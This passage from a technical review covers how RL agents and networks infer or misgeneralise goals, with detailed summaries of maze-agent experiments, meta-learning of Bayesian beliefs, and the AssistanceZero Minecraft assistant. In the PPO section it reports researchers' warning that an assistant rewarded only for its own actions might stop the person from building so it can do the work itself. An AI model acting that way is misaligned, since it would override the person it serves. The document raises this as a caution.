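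They then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It outputs 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each of which is a rough map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high values followed the cheese when the researchers moved it. To test whether the network used these 11 channels, they replaced the values in them with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

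Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by changing one of the layer's 32,768 values. Setting a single value in one of the 11 channels to 5.5 often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. But the agent sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignored the cheese, and places far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

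This partly answers the question of where the goal is. The network records the cheese's location in 11 channels, and an engineer can change the agent's destination by editing them. But that location is a fact about the maze, like the position of a wall. The channels contain no estimate of whether the designer wanted the agent to reach the cheese or the corner. How much weight the network gives the cheese relative to the corner depends on distances and on other parts of the network that the researchers did not isolate.

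### Preferences that nobody trained

Each of these experiments tested one or two conflicts between goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested how the same agents choose across hundreds of conflicts, and how the agents' training history affects those choices.

Each maze was an 8 × 8 grid containing one red, blue or black object shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

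The test mazes contained two objects instead of one, so these agents faced a choice they had never had to make in training. With one new colour and two new shapes added, there were 24 possible objects and therefore 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 mazes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object, if either, it reached first within 200 steps.

Their choices were nevertheless orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and modelled the probability that the agent would choose object A over object B as

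P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, applied to a machine. The model can fail because it ties different choices together. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each score gap is 1, so the model predicts that it will choose A over C 88% of the time. To test the model, the researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs. This figure excludes near-ties and is an average over a larger group of 298 agents, some of which were trained with a second object in the maze that earned no reward.

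The scores show that agents trained on objects whose colour and shape always came together usually gave more weight to shape than to colour. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But the pattern varied between objects. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had little preference for diamonds.

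Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to a known bias of convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line favoured colour, and the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied is convolutional too. The bias seems to depend on the particular objects and network, which makes it hard to predict which goal a new agent will learn.

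Early goals also persisted. An agent that first learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds after the second stage, even though neither had earned it any reward for 3 million steps. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited its preference for the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses placed more value on red, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

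This last result resembles Bayesian inference. An agent that assumed a single goal throughout would conclude from the two stages that the goal was red objects, since red is the only feature the stages share. But Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the evidence comes in, and Brown and Young found that reversing the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature. The cross often had much less influence on those preferences if it came second.

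They also built a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Simulated training raises the value of the rewarded object and spreads the increase over features in fixed proportions, which the researchers fitted to the data. In the fitted model, training on a red cross raises the value of crosses about twice as much as the value of red. As in the tiny policy, these proportions come from the network, not the reward.

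With 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, the model predicted the direction of 87.7% of choices. Accuracy fell to 77.3% when the model considered only the last stage of training, so earlier goals matter. It fell only to 87.1% when the model ignored the order of the stages, so order matters much less overall, though its effect is large in some cases. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network, one training method and at most two stages, and they don't claim that the same features would dominate in other settings.

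### One trade-off or several goals?

Coherent preferences in situations that training never covered could suggest that an agent has a single, settled goal. On the simplest reading of Brown and Young's scores, each agent has a fixed exchange rate between features such as redness and being a cross, and applies it to every pair of objects. Such an agent isn't uncertain about its goal, just as a shopper who likes both low prices and good quality isn't uncertain about what she wants if she knows exactly how much of one she would give up for the other.

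The scores alone can't rule out doubt, though. Suppose an agent chose at random at the start of each maze whether to pursue crosses or red objects. It would choose a red cross over a red ring 75% of the time, a red ring over a blue ring 75% of the time, and a red cross over a blue ring every time. The score model would predict 90% for the last pair instead of 100%, but it would correctly predict which object the agent prefers in all three pairs. In Brown and Young's test, the predicted probabilities were off by about nine percentage points on average, so the test doesn't exclude some such mixing.

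An agent with a reward posterior could also produce coherent choices. If it gave even odds to "crosses" and "red objects" and had no way to learn more, it would plan for the average of the two rewards, which is optimal by Ramachandran and Amir's theorem. It would value a red cross at 1, a red ring or a blue cross at 0.5, and a blue ring at 0. Its choices would look just like those of an agent with a settled liking for both features. The maze agent's tendency to go for nearby cheese and otherwise head for the corner is ambiguous in the same way, because an agent unsure whether the designer meant the cheese or the corner might also go for whichever was closer.

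The difference would show only if the agent received evidence. If told that the designer wants crosses, an agent with a posterior would stop pursuing red rings, while an agent with a fixed exchange rate would carry on as before. Brown and Young did not run this test, but the design of their agents makes the result fairly predictable. The network computes each action from the current image alone, so it has no memory of earlier events in the maze. A message on the screen could affect its actions while it was there, but no message appeared in training, so the network had no chance to learn what one meant. Only another round of training reliably changed these agents' exchange rate.

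## Can a policy with no reward posterior act as if it had one?

Brown and Young's networks had no memory, and each trained on one goal for millions of steps, so they never had to work out which goal applied. If a network has a memory and the goal changes between episodes without announcement, a policy that can work out the current goal from what it observes will earn more reward than one that can't. Training a network this way is called meta-training, and in theory it leads the network to act like an agent with a reward posterior, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into it.

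### Averaging over hidden goals

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the argument. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a goal g with probability P(g) and resets the network's memory. The network then plays the episode without being told the goal. Training raises the average return over all these episodes:

J(π) = Σ_g P(g) × E[return | g, π]

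A Bayesian planner with the prior P(g) maximizes the same quantity and, like the network, can base its actions only on the history h. So if training finds the best possible policy, that policy earns as much as the planner.

In the coin game, the posterior comes from frequencies in the training episodes. Suppose every episode takes place in the test level, and the goal is the coin in half of them and the right-hand end in the other half. Before the agent moves, the designer plays the level once, running the correct way 88% of the time. In 1,000 episodes, she runs left in 440 of the 500 where the goal is the coin, and in 60 of the 500 where it is the right-hand end. She therefore runs left in 500 episodes, and the goal is the coin in 88% of those. At that probability, asking still earns slightly more than running left, so training favours asking.

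An agent with a reward posterior calculates the same 88%. The network calculates nothing of the sort, but its training episodes come in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives. Ortega and colleagues describe the episodes as implicitly filtered according to Bayes' rule. In general,

P(g | h) ∝ P(g) × P(observations in h | g, actions in h)

The network's actions also affect how often a history occurs, but because the network doesn't observe the goal, this effect is the same under every goal and cancels out.

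The network can respond to the designer's runs only if its memory holds information about them. A Bayesian agent would need to store one number, how many more times she has run left than right. The network's memory has to separate any two histories that call for different behaviour later, but training doesn't force it to merge histories that call for the same behaviour. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, one that updates its memory at every step, to predict tosses of a biased coin. A Bayesian predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far. They plotted this network's memory states, which formed a grid that looked much like a grid of these two counts.

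The training signal matters as much as the hidden goals. In another version of the procedure, the network learns to copy an expert who knows the hidden task. In the coin game, this expert never asks because she knows the answer, so a perfect copy would never ask either. With even odds, the copy would run left half the time and earn 0 on average. Only training on the return of the whole episode rewards the network for gathering information.

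The argument also assumes that training finds the best policy, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. The network needs enough memory, and the tasks it is later given must be among those it trained on. Even then, a policy that maximizes average return makes no allowance for whether the probabilities are well founded.

### Do trained networks do what the argument predicts?

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the argument on 14 small tasks whose Bayesian solutions they could compute. In ten of them, the network predicted the next observation from the earlier ones. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts, so it is uncertain about the reward function itself. Each episode lasted 20 steps. For each task, the researchers trained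 ten LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network.

After training, the networks' behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from that of the Bayesian agents. The researchers compared predictions directly, but for bandits they compared total rewards, because different policies can be equally good. Networks that started from different random weights also behaved almost identically.

Two agents can behave alike for different reasons, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared their internal workings. They treated each agent as a machine that moves from one memory state to the next with each input. One machine simulates another if every state of the second has a matching state in the first, where matching states produce the same output and move to matching states when given the same input. If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent. Real networks only approximate this,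 so they trained another network to translate states from one machine to the other, and measured the errors in the translated states and in the outputs those states produced.

Translating the trained networks' states into the Bayesian agents' states worked very well. The reverse direction worked less well, and the translated states sometimes produced the wrong outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks store more than they need. A Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, but a network may be in a different state after each sequence, and a translation of the Bayesian agent's one state can't produce both.

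Untrained networks often did as well as trained ones on the state measure. A recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different memory state for each history, so a flexible enough translator can recover almost anything from its memory, including a Bayesian posterior. Recovering a posterior from a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses it. The stronger evidence is that the trained networks' behaviour matched and that the translated states led to the right outputs.

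de Vries, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks*, looked for something more specific, a sensible degree of confidence. They treated the memory of a trained recurrent agent as the centre of a bell curve over possible tasks, and estimated the curve's width from how sensitively the network responded to small changes in its memory. As evidence accumulates, a proper posterior should narrow and then stop moving. On a five-armed bandit and a small grid with a hidden goal, the estimated curve kept narrowing, but the difference between successive curves grew. Agents that had learned an explicit distribution over tasks settled down as expected. Even so, the plain recurrent agents earned the most reward.

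Some of the growing difference may come from the narrowing, since a shift of the same size makes a larger difference when the curve is narrow. De Vries and colleagues also constructed the bell curve themselves, and they acknowledge that it may not fit what the network learned. Their result is compatible with Mikulik and colleagues' finding, because a memory can contain everything needed to act well without its numbers behaving like a probability distribution. But anyone using the recurrent agent's apparent confidence as a warning sign would have been misled.

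### Belief states in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can reread the whole input at every step, so they don't need to compress it into a single memory state. Researchers have nevertheless found posteriors in their activations. The standard test uses a hidden Markov model, a process that emits symbols while moving between states an observer can't see. The observer's posterior over those states is called a belief state.

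In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol produced by processes with hidden states. One process had three hidden states, so each belief state, the probabilities assigned to those three, is a point in a triangle, and the reachable points form a fractal. A linear formula recovered the same fractal from the 64 numbers in the network's residual stream, the running record that each layer reads and adds to. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the formula no longer recovered the fractal.

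In a second process, many different belief states imply the same next symbol but different later ones. The network was trained only to predict the next symbol, yet it kept these states apart. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the corresponding distances inside the network, compared with 31% for distances between next-symbol probabilities. An agent with an uncertain goal also needs to keep apart states that differ only in their later consequences, because the designer's first run may not affect the agent's actions until much later.

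Large language models do something similar with unfamiliar processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed for the study. The models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From that point, linear functions of the activations at the best layer explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the belief state, depending on the process and the model.

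Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models use this information. They changed the activations at the last ten letters to represent a different belief state. The models' predictions moved towards those that the new belief state implied, and inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. This is much better evidence than a readout alone, since it rules out the possibility that the model stores the information without using it.

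However, the models didn't use all the information in their activations. Qwen3.5-9B, the model the paper examines most closely, typically predicted about as well as a rule that looks only at the last three to five letters, though its activations contained enough information to do better. Balcells and colleagues also point out that next-letter probabilities can be computed directly from the belief state, so their changes may have worked only through those probabilities. Whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions is unresolved. They chose processes that are fairly predictable and have distinctive belief states, so the result may not hold for other processes.

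Neither study involves a goal, since the hidden state belongs to a generator of symbols and the network gets no reward for learning more about it. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) comes closer. The researchers trained a six-layer transformer on records of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world, without goal labels. A linear formula could predict the current subgoal from the network's activations. These predictions were less accurate when the network had trained for more than 100,000 steps, so further training can make a goal harder to read. The subgoals belonged to whoever produced the behaviour, though, and the network only had to continue it.

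### Giving the belief to the policy

Designers can represent the belief explicitly rather than rely on one forming in the network during training. In VariBAD, for instance, the policy takes an inferred distribution over tasks as an input. The policy still learns how to act on each belief from reward alone, so the design lies between a reward posterior with a programmed planner and a policy trained end to end.

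*Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity* (Poiani, Tirinzoni and Restelli, 2021) describes TRIO, a method for tasks that change over time. Its inference network, trained on tasks whose true parameters are known, outputs a Gaussian distribution for each hidden task parameter. The policy is trained with PPO and receives the current state along with the mean and spread of each distribution. The inference network also takes a prior as input, which varies during training. After training, TRIO estimates the parameters of each task it meets, extrapolates from them to predict those of the next task, and uses the prediction as its new prior.

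Poiani and colleagues also tried a simpler policy that knows the task during training. In use, it samples a task from the belief at each step and acts as if that task were the true one. It performed competitively in their simulations. In the coin game, though, it would never ask, for the same reason that a copy of an expert wouldn't. It has access to the belief but never learned how to act when the belief is spread over more than one task.

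Representing the belief separately helps most when the agent has to give up reward to get information. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks of nearly the same shape. In both, a recurrent network compressed the history into a narrow layer, from which a policy chose actions. In the plain agent, reward trained the whole network. In the other, the narrow layer represented a distribution and learned by predicting the next observation and reward, while reward trained only the policy.

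On simple bandits, both agents earned close to the Bayesian optimum, as in the 2020 experiments, but Mikulik and colleagues' simulation test showed that the plain agent's narrow layer was further from the Bayesian belief state than the other agent's. In the Tiger task, an agent chooses between two doors, one hiding a treasure worth 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. It can also listen for the tiger, which gives an unreliable clue and reduces its reward by 1. Both agents did well on the easier versions, but only the agent with the predictive layer came close to the optimum when the tiger could move and the clues were poor.

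Another task closely resembles asking the designer. One of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1, and the winning arm changes from episode to episode. An eleventh arm gives 1 or less, but the amount reveals the winner, so a reward of 0.3 means that the third arm is the winner. The agent with the predictive layer learned to pull the eleventh arm first and then the winner. The plain agent also learned to pull the eleventh arm first, but it didn't consistently use what it found out.

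The coin game shows why this combination is hard to learn. Suppose the two goals are equally common, and the network has not yet learned to follow the designer's answer. Its average reward is 0 if it doesn't ask and −0.2 if it does. Asking beats not asking only once the network follows the answer often enough, and it can practise following answers only in episodes where it asks. A programmed planner doesn't have this problem, because it works out in advance what it would do with each answer.

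Kuo and colleagues also found some benefit in new situations. They trained agents on a Tiger task with clues that were 70% accurate, then tested them with clues that were 80% accurate. The agent with the predictive layer lost about 16 points on average, compared with about 26 for the plain agent. All these tasks are small enough to have a known Bayesian solution, so the advantage could be larger or smaller elsewhere. But the results show that a plain network can fall well short of the Bayesian policy even when the goal varies during training and a good policy is within its reach.

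### What has to vary in training

Now suppose that training does work as the theory predicts. The coin is on the left in every training level, and the agent can ask for a penalty of 0.2, but it sees no flag and no demonstration. The goal is the right-hand end in a share q of the levels and the coin in the rest, where q is at most a half. Running left without asking earns

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

Asking earns 0.8 as before, so the best policy asks only if the rarer goal occurs in more than 10% of the levels.

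| Share of levels where the right-hand end is the goal | Run left without asking | Ask, then follow the answer | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.8 | Ask |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 | Ask |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.8 | Run left |
| 0% | 1 | 0.8 | Run left |

This matches the 90% threshold for an agent with a reward posterior, with the share of training levels in place of the prior.

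When the goal is at the right-hand end in 5% of levels, the policy runs left and is wrong in one level out of twenty. If the right-hand end is never the goal, asking never increases reward, so the policy learns neither to ask nor to follow the answer "the right-hand end". The two policies differ if the designer plays a few levels first, because the one trained at 5% can get more reward by learning to notice when she runs right, while the other gains nothing from watching her.

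Varying the goal in training isn't enough by itself to teach the network to ask which goal applies. Suppose the goal is the coin in half the levels and the right-hand end in the other half, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. Running right then earns 1 every time, as in the original game, so the network learns not to ask and has no learned tendency to ask in the test level. A planner programmed with even odds on the two goals would still ask there.

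A trained policy's uncertainty therefore covers only differences that varied in training and affected the reward. Its prior is the mix of training tasks, which may not match what the designer believes. If she thinks the two goals are equally likely but the right-hand end is the goal in only 5% of her training levels, the policy runs left without asking. Ortega and colleagues suggest that designers can make a policy more sensitive to risk by changing how often each task appears, depending on how well the policy does on it. Here, the training program would keep adding levels where the right-hand end is the goal, because the policy gets those wrong. Once their share passed 10%, the policy would get more reward by asking.

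With a design like TRIO's, the designer could also change the prior after training. The training program would vary q between 0 and 1 and give it to the network as an input. A network that learned the best policy would ask whenever q was between 0.1 and 0.9, and the designer could later set q to 0.5 without retraining. She could still adjust only the odds between the coin and the right-hand end, because no training level rewarded anything else.

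## Does predicting the goal explicitly work better than training end to end?

Kuo and colleagues compared their two networks on tasks small enough to solve exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues compared similar designs on a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in the block-building game Minecraft. AssistanceZero, which learned with the help of explicit goal predictions, was far more useful than assistants trained end to end from reward. It is harder to tell how much of its advantage came from those predictions.

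### A house that only the builder can see

In this assistance game, the shared reward depends on a finished house that only the person can see. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Both players gain 1 when an action brings the grid closer to the finished house and lose 1 when an action takes it further away.

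At the start of each episode, a program picks a house as the goal from a collection that people built for an earlier study. More than 10^400 goals are possible, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games, so the assistant can't store a probability for each one. But houses are regular, so a few blocks are good evidence about the rest. Once the person has outlined a foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing what will be built on it, but it would need to know much more to add the final decorations. Laidlaw and colleagues tested every assistant on houses not used in training.

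At any one location, the assistant's choice resembles the one in the coin game. If the house has stone there with probability p and air otherwise, placing stone is worth 2p − 1 on average, so the assistant should do it only if p is above a half. It can also wait for more evidence from the blocks the person places, but then the person does more of the work. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a smaller building task. A helper that works out the goal late helps little, and one that settles on a wrong goal early can incur a large penalty when it has to change course.

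### How the model-free assistant learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the person with a network that imitates recorded players, which let them train assistants over millions of steps. They began with PPO, the policy-gradient method that Langosco and colleagues used. PPO easily trained agents to build a house they could see. When the house was hidden, a PPO assistant with memory built 0.0% of it, and one without memory built 2.2%.

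They blame noise in the reward. The assistant is rewarded for the person's actions as well as its own, but it can influence the person's actions only indirectly. Even a block that is likely to be right sometimes turns out to be wrong, and episodes last up to 1,500 steps. Early in training, the clearest signal is that placing and breaking blocks usually loses reward, so the policy learns to build little or nothing.

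Suppose that 30% of the blocks an untrained assistant places are right. It loses 0.4 reward per block on average, so training makes it place fewer blocks of any kind before it has learned which ones are right. It has to predict the house to build well, but predicting the house brings no reward until it builds. The network that had to learn both to ask the designer and to follow the answer had the same problem.

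Two changes helped a little. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions raised its share of the house to 3.5%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself. Adding a training signal for choosing the right type of block raised the share to 7.2%, the best result for PPO.

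### A goal predictor and a search

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, which knows the rules of its game and what counts as winning when it searches for a move. The Minecraft assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which house she wants, so AssistanceZero uses a network to predict both. The network reads the history h and feeds the result into four "heads", small groups of layers that each compute one output:

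- The policy head gives the probability of each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the return from this point on.
- The reward parameter head gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house.
- The human action head gives the probability of each action the person might take next.

The reward parameter head, or goal head, outputs an approximate reward posterior. It treats each location separately, so it can't represent the belief that a wall will be either all stone or all wood. This doesn't matter for scoring a single action, because the reward adds up block by block.

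To choose an action, AssistanceZero repeats the following steps, 100 times per decision during training:

1. Start from the current history and pick an assistant action that has done well in the search so far, or that the policy head favours and the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw an action for the person from the human action head, and add both actions to the history.
3. Estimate the reward for the two actions by averaging over the houses that the goal head considers possible.
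4. Continue from the new history until the search reaches one it hasn't visited, and run the network on it to get a value.
5. Use that value and the rewards along the way to update the estimate for every action on the path.

In the first step, the search picks the assistant action a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Q(h, a) is the average return the search has found for action a from history h, N(h) is the number of times it has picked any action from h, N(h, a) is the number of times it has picked a from h, and c controls how much it explores. After the last repetition, the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.

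The search branches on pairs of moves, one by the assistant and one by the person, and goals enter only through the average in the third step. The search can still account for what the assistant might learn. If the person places a roof block in one branch, the network takes that move as input and makes a new prediction of the house, which the rest of the branch uses. Like the planner in an assistance POMDP, the search can therefore find that waiting for the person's next move is better.

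Training minimizes a loss with five terms, averaged over the steps of each episode:

L = λ_policy KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ_value (V − G)² − λ_reward log p(θ | h) + λ_prev KL(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ)) − λ_action log p(a_H | h)

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are the same. The policy term trains the policy head to copy the search's choices, and the value term trains the value head to match the return G that followed. The reward term trains the goal head on the true house θ, which is available because the training program sampled it. The action term does the same for the person's actual move. The remaining term penalizes the goal head for moving away from the predictions it made when the episode was recorded, because without this penalty the head tended to overfit to the most recent houses.

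This network learns the posterior from labels, without a programmed likelihood or rationality coefficient. The reward term is smallest on average when the goal head's probabilities match the frequencies in the training episodes, and Ortega and colleagues argue that these frequencies are the Bayesian posterior. In their version, the policy learns from reward instead of labels.

| Assistant | Share of the house built by the assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house finished |
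|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| PPO with memory | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| PPO without memory | 2.2% | 200 | 72.4% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 3.5% | 200 | 74.0% |
| The same, with a signal for the right block type | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |
| AssistanceZero, policy head alone | 27.3% | 158 | 80.2% |

### Where the advantage comes from

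The last row of the table is the most informative for comparing explicit and implicit goals. When Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training and let the policy head choose every action, the assistant did just as well, so its advantage over PPO doesn't depend on extra computation when it acts. The policy head doesn't read the goal head's output, since both take their input from the same shared layers. With search off, deleting the other three heads wouldn't change the assistant's behavior.

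The remaining network turns a history into action probabilities, and no part of it outputs a goal. Some of its work, such as digging a foundation, requires little knowledge of the house. But it built more than a quarter of houses it had never seen and saved the person 42 actions, which is hard to explain unless it responds to what she builds. It seems to handle uncertainty within an episode without computing an explicit posterior or planning over one.

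However, this policy did not learn end to end, because explicit goal predictions shaped it in two ways. First, the goal head's errors adjusted the shared layers that the policy head relies on, and the reward term had three times the weight of the policy term. Second, the policy head learned to copy a search that used goal predictions to score every imagined action.

PPO had none of this, and it also had no predictions of the person's moves. It trained for 300 rounds (about 4.9 million steps), while AssistanceZero trained for 500 (about 8.2 million) and also reused old episodes. Because the two methods differ in all these ways, the gap of about 20 percentage points in the table can't be attributed to goal prediction alone.

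Laidlaw and colleagues ran further experiments that separate some of these causes. They gave the best PPO assistant a goal head similar to AssistanceZero's and trained it with the same loss. Its share of the house fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. Among the 21 PPO variants in these experiments, five pairs differ only in the goal loss. Adding it raised the assistant's share by at most 0.6 percentage points and lowered it in three of the pairs.

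The exact differences between PPO variants deserve little weight, because the assistant without a memory that was rewarded only for its own actions scored 3.5% in the main comparison but 0.0% in this larger set, with what appear to be the same settings. Still, none of the variants with a goal head helped much. Learning to predict the house apparently isn't enough if the policy still has to learn from noisy reward how to use the prediction. This resembles Balcells and colleagues' finding that language models can hold more information about a hidden state than they use.

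Two experiments each removed one part of AssistanceZero. In these tests, the full method built 25.2% of the house. Without a memory, it built −0.6%, meaning it did slightly more harm than good. Without the penalty on changes to its goal predictions, it built 18.1%, and the person needed 167 actions instead of 154. This is the only experiment that changes the goal predictor but keeps the search. It suggests that better predictions make a better assistant, but the 25.2% and 18.1% figures are each uncertain by about five points, so the difference could be partly chance.

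Laidlaw and colleagues did not test AssistanceZero without the goal head. They couldn't just remove it, because the search needs some estimate of the reward. An informative test would have the network predict the reward of each action directly, without predicting a house. MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, predicts rewards this way, though it assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the current state. If such a version matched AssistanceZero, the advantage would come from learning a model and searching with it. If it did much worse, predicting the goal explicitly would explain part of the advantage.

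These results do not guarantee that AssistanceZero is close to the best possible assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes it as performing well in practice but lacking a proof that it learns to play optimally, and develops algorithms that have such a proof. Such a proof would still not show which design learns faster with the network, training time and number of goals used in the Minecraft game.

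### Which simulated person to train with

The goal head learns from episodes with a simulated person, so its posterior is only as good as that simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 episodes, with an experienced player assisting in half of the episodes, and compared eight simulated people with the recordings. Two only maximized reward, one using PPO with some added randomness, which approximates a Boltzmann-rational person, and the other using AlphaZero. Three imitated the recordings. The last three used piKL, which combines imitation with a search for reward, to choose actions that were both useful and typical of people.

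| Simulated person | Error in predicting people's actions (lower is better) | Share of the house finished alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The imitation figures are for the versions that learned from all 18 episodes. Those versions predicted individual actions well, but their small mistakes accumulated and they built too slowly. Adding the search fixed the slow building with almost no loss of accuracy.

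The approximately Boltzmann-rational human model was the worst predictor of what people did. Most methods for inferring a reward posterior assume this kind of model, so the result is a reason for caution about them, although Laidlaw and colleagues report only one setting of its randomness and a more random version might have predicted better. They also trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the two reward maximizers did worst, and those trained with the imitation-and-search models generally did best. An assistant trained with a near-perfect builder presumably misinterprets the slower, less tidy work of a realistic one.

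### Help for real people

For their final assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues chose a simulated person that combined imitation with search. They compared this assistant with two others that, like many commercial assistants, learned by copying people. The first had learned from 10,000 simulated episodes to predict the builder's next action without seeing the house. Much like a code-completion tool, it acted only when it was confident about what she would do next. This simple form of caution requires no statement of the goal. The second was trained further to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recordings, which is known as supervised fine-tuning.

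With the simulated person, the predictor built 2.3% of the house, the fine-tuned assistant 2.9% and AssistanceZero 26.0%. The person needed 245 actions alone, 240 with the predictor, 241 with the fine-tuned assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. The researchers tried 540 combinations of fine-tuning settings, but the assistant had only nine recorded episodes of expert help to copy, so more episodes might have narrowed the gap.

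In a study, sixteen people then each built one house five times. The first time was for practice. After that they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. Only the participants could see a transparent outline of the finished house. Nobody told them which assistant they were building with.

On a five-point helpfulness scale, participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Laidlaw and colleagues published videos of it continuing a roof that a person had started, so that the person could work on another part of the house.

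The study confirms that the assistant could work out part of what real people wanted, even though it had trained only with a simulated person. It doesn't compare explicit and end-to-end training, because no participant built with a PPO assistant. It also didn't test the policy head alone. The simulated results suggest that participants would have found the policy head about as helpful, but those results are totals, so they don't show whether it would correct its mistakes as readily.

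Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes an open-source demonstration with the same setup, in which an assistant learns from a player's actions. The demonstration extends the method but does not compare designs.

### When an explicit goal helps less

Explicit goal prediction matters less when there are only a few goals. *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021) trains a helper in a 7 × 7 grid where another agent walks to one of four goals. The helper sees the first four steps of four earlier walks by the same agent, then decides whether to open a shortcut through a wall, which carries a penalty. It never sees the agent's reward function, but it earns reward when the agent succeeds.

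| Helper | Average return |
|---|---|
| Cannot watch earlier walks | −4.82 |
| Watches them and learns end to end | −4.66 |
| First learns to predict the agent's actions | −4.59 |
| First learns to predict the agent's goal | −4.59 |
| Receives the true goal | −4.48 |

End-to-end training closed almost half of the gap between a helper with no information about the goal and one that knew it. The network learned to group the agents by goal without being given the goals. Learning to predict the goal first closed about two thirds of the gap, and training was faster and steadier.

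The difference between the two is about as large as the variation between runs of the end-to-end helper. The helpers that made predictions first also had extra recordings to learn from. Predicting the agent's actions worked as well as predicting its goal, so the benefit seems to come from learning to interpret behaviour, with or without goal labels. As in AssistanceZero, the goal predictions were used only for training, and Keurulainen and colleagues removed the prediction layer before they trained the helper to act.

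A network can also be built so that its output has to pass through its explicit beliefs, which may work better than adding a prediction task to shared layers. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares the two designs for predicting an agent's goal from its movements. One network learned to predict the agent's desires and beliefs as an extra task, which usually improved its goal predictions. A second network had to route its prediction through an explicit representation of those desires and beliefs. The second was more accurate than the first in seven of eight test conditions with unfamiliar beliefs, and 0.21 points behind in the eighth. In one condition with new agents, it scored 55.9% against 44.9%. These results support explicit beliefs more directly than the Minecraft results do, but the networks only predict and don't have to help anyone.

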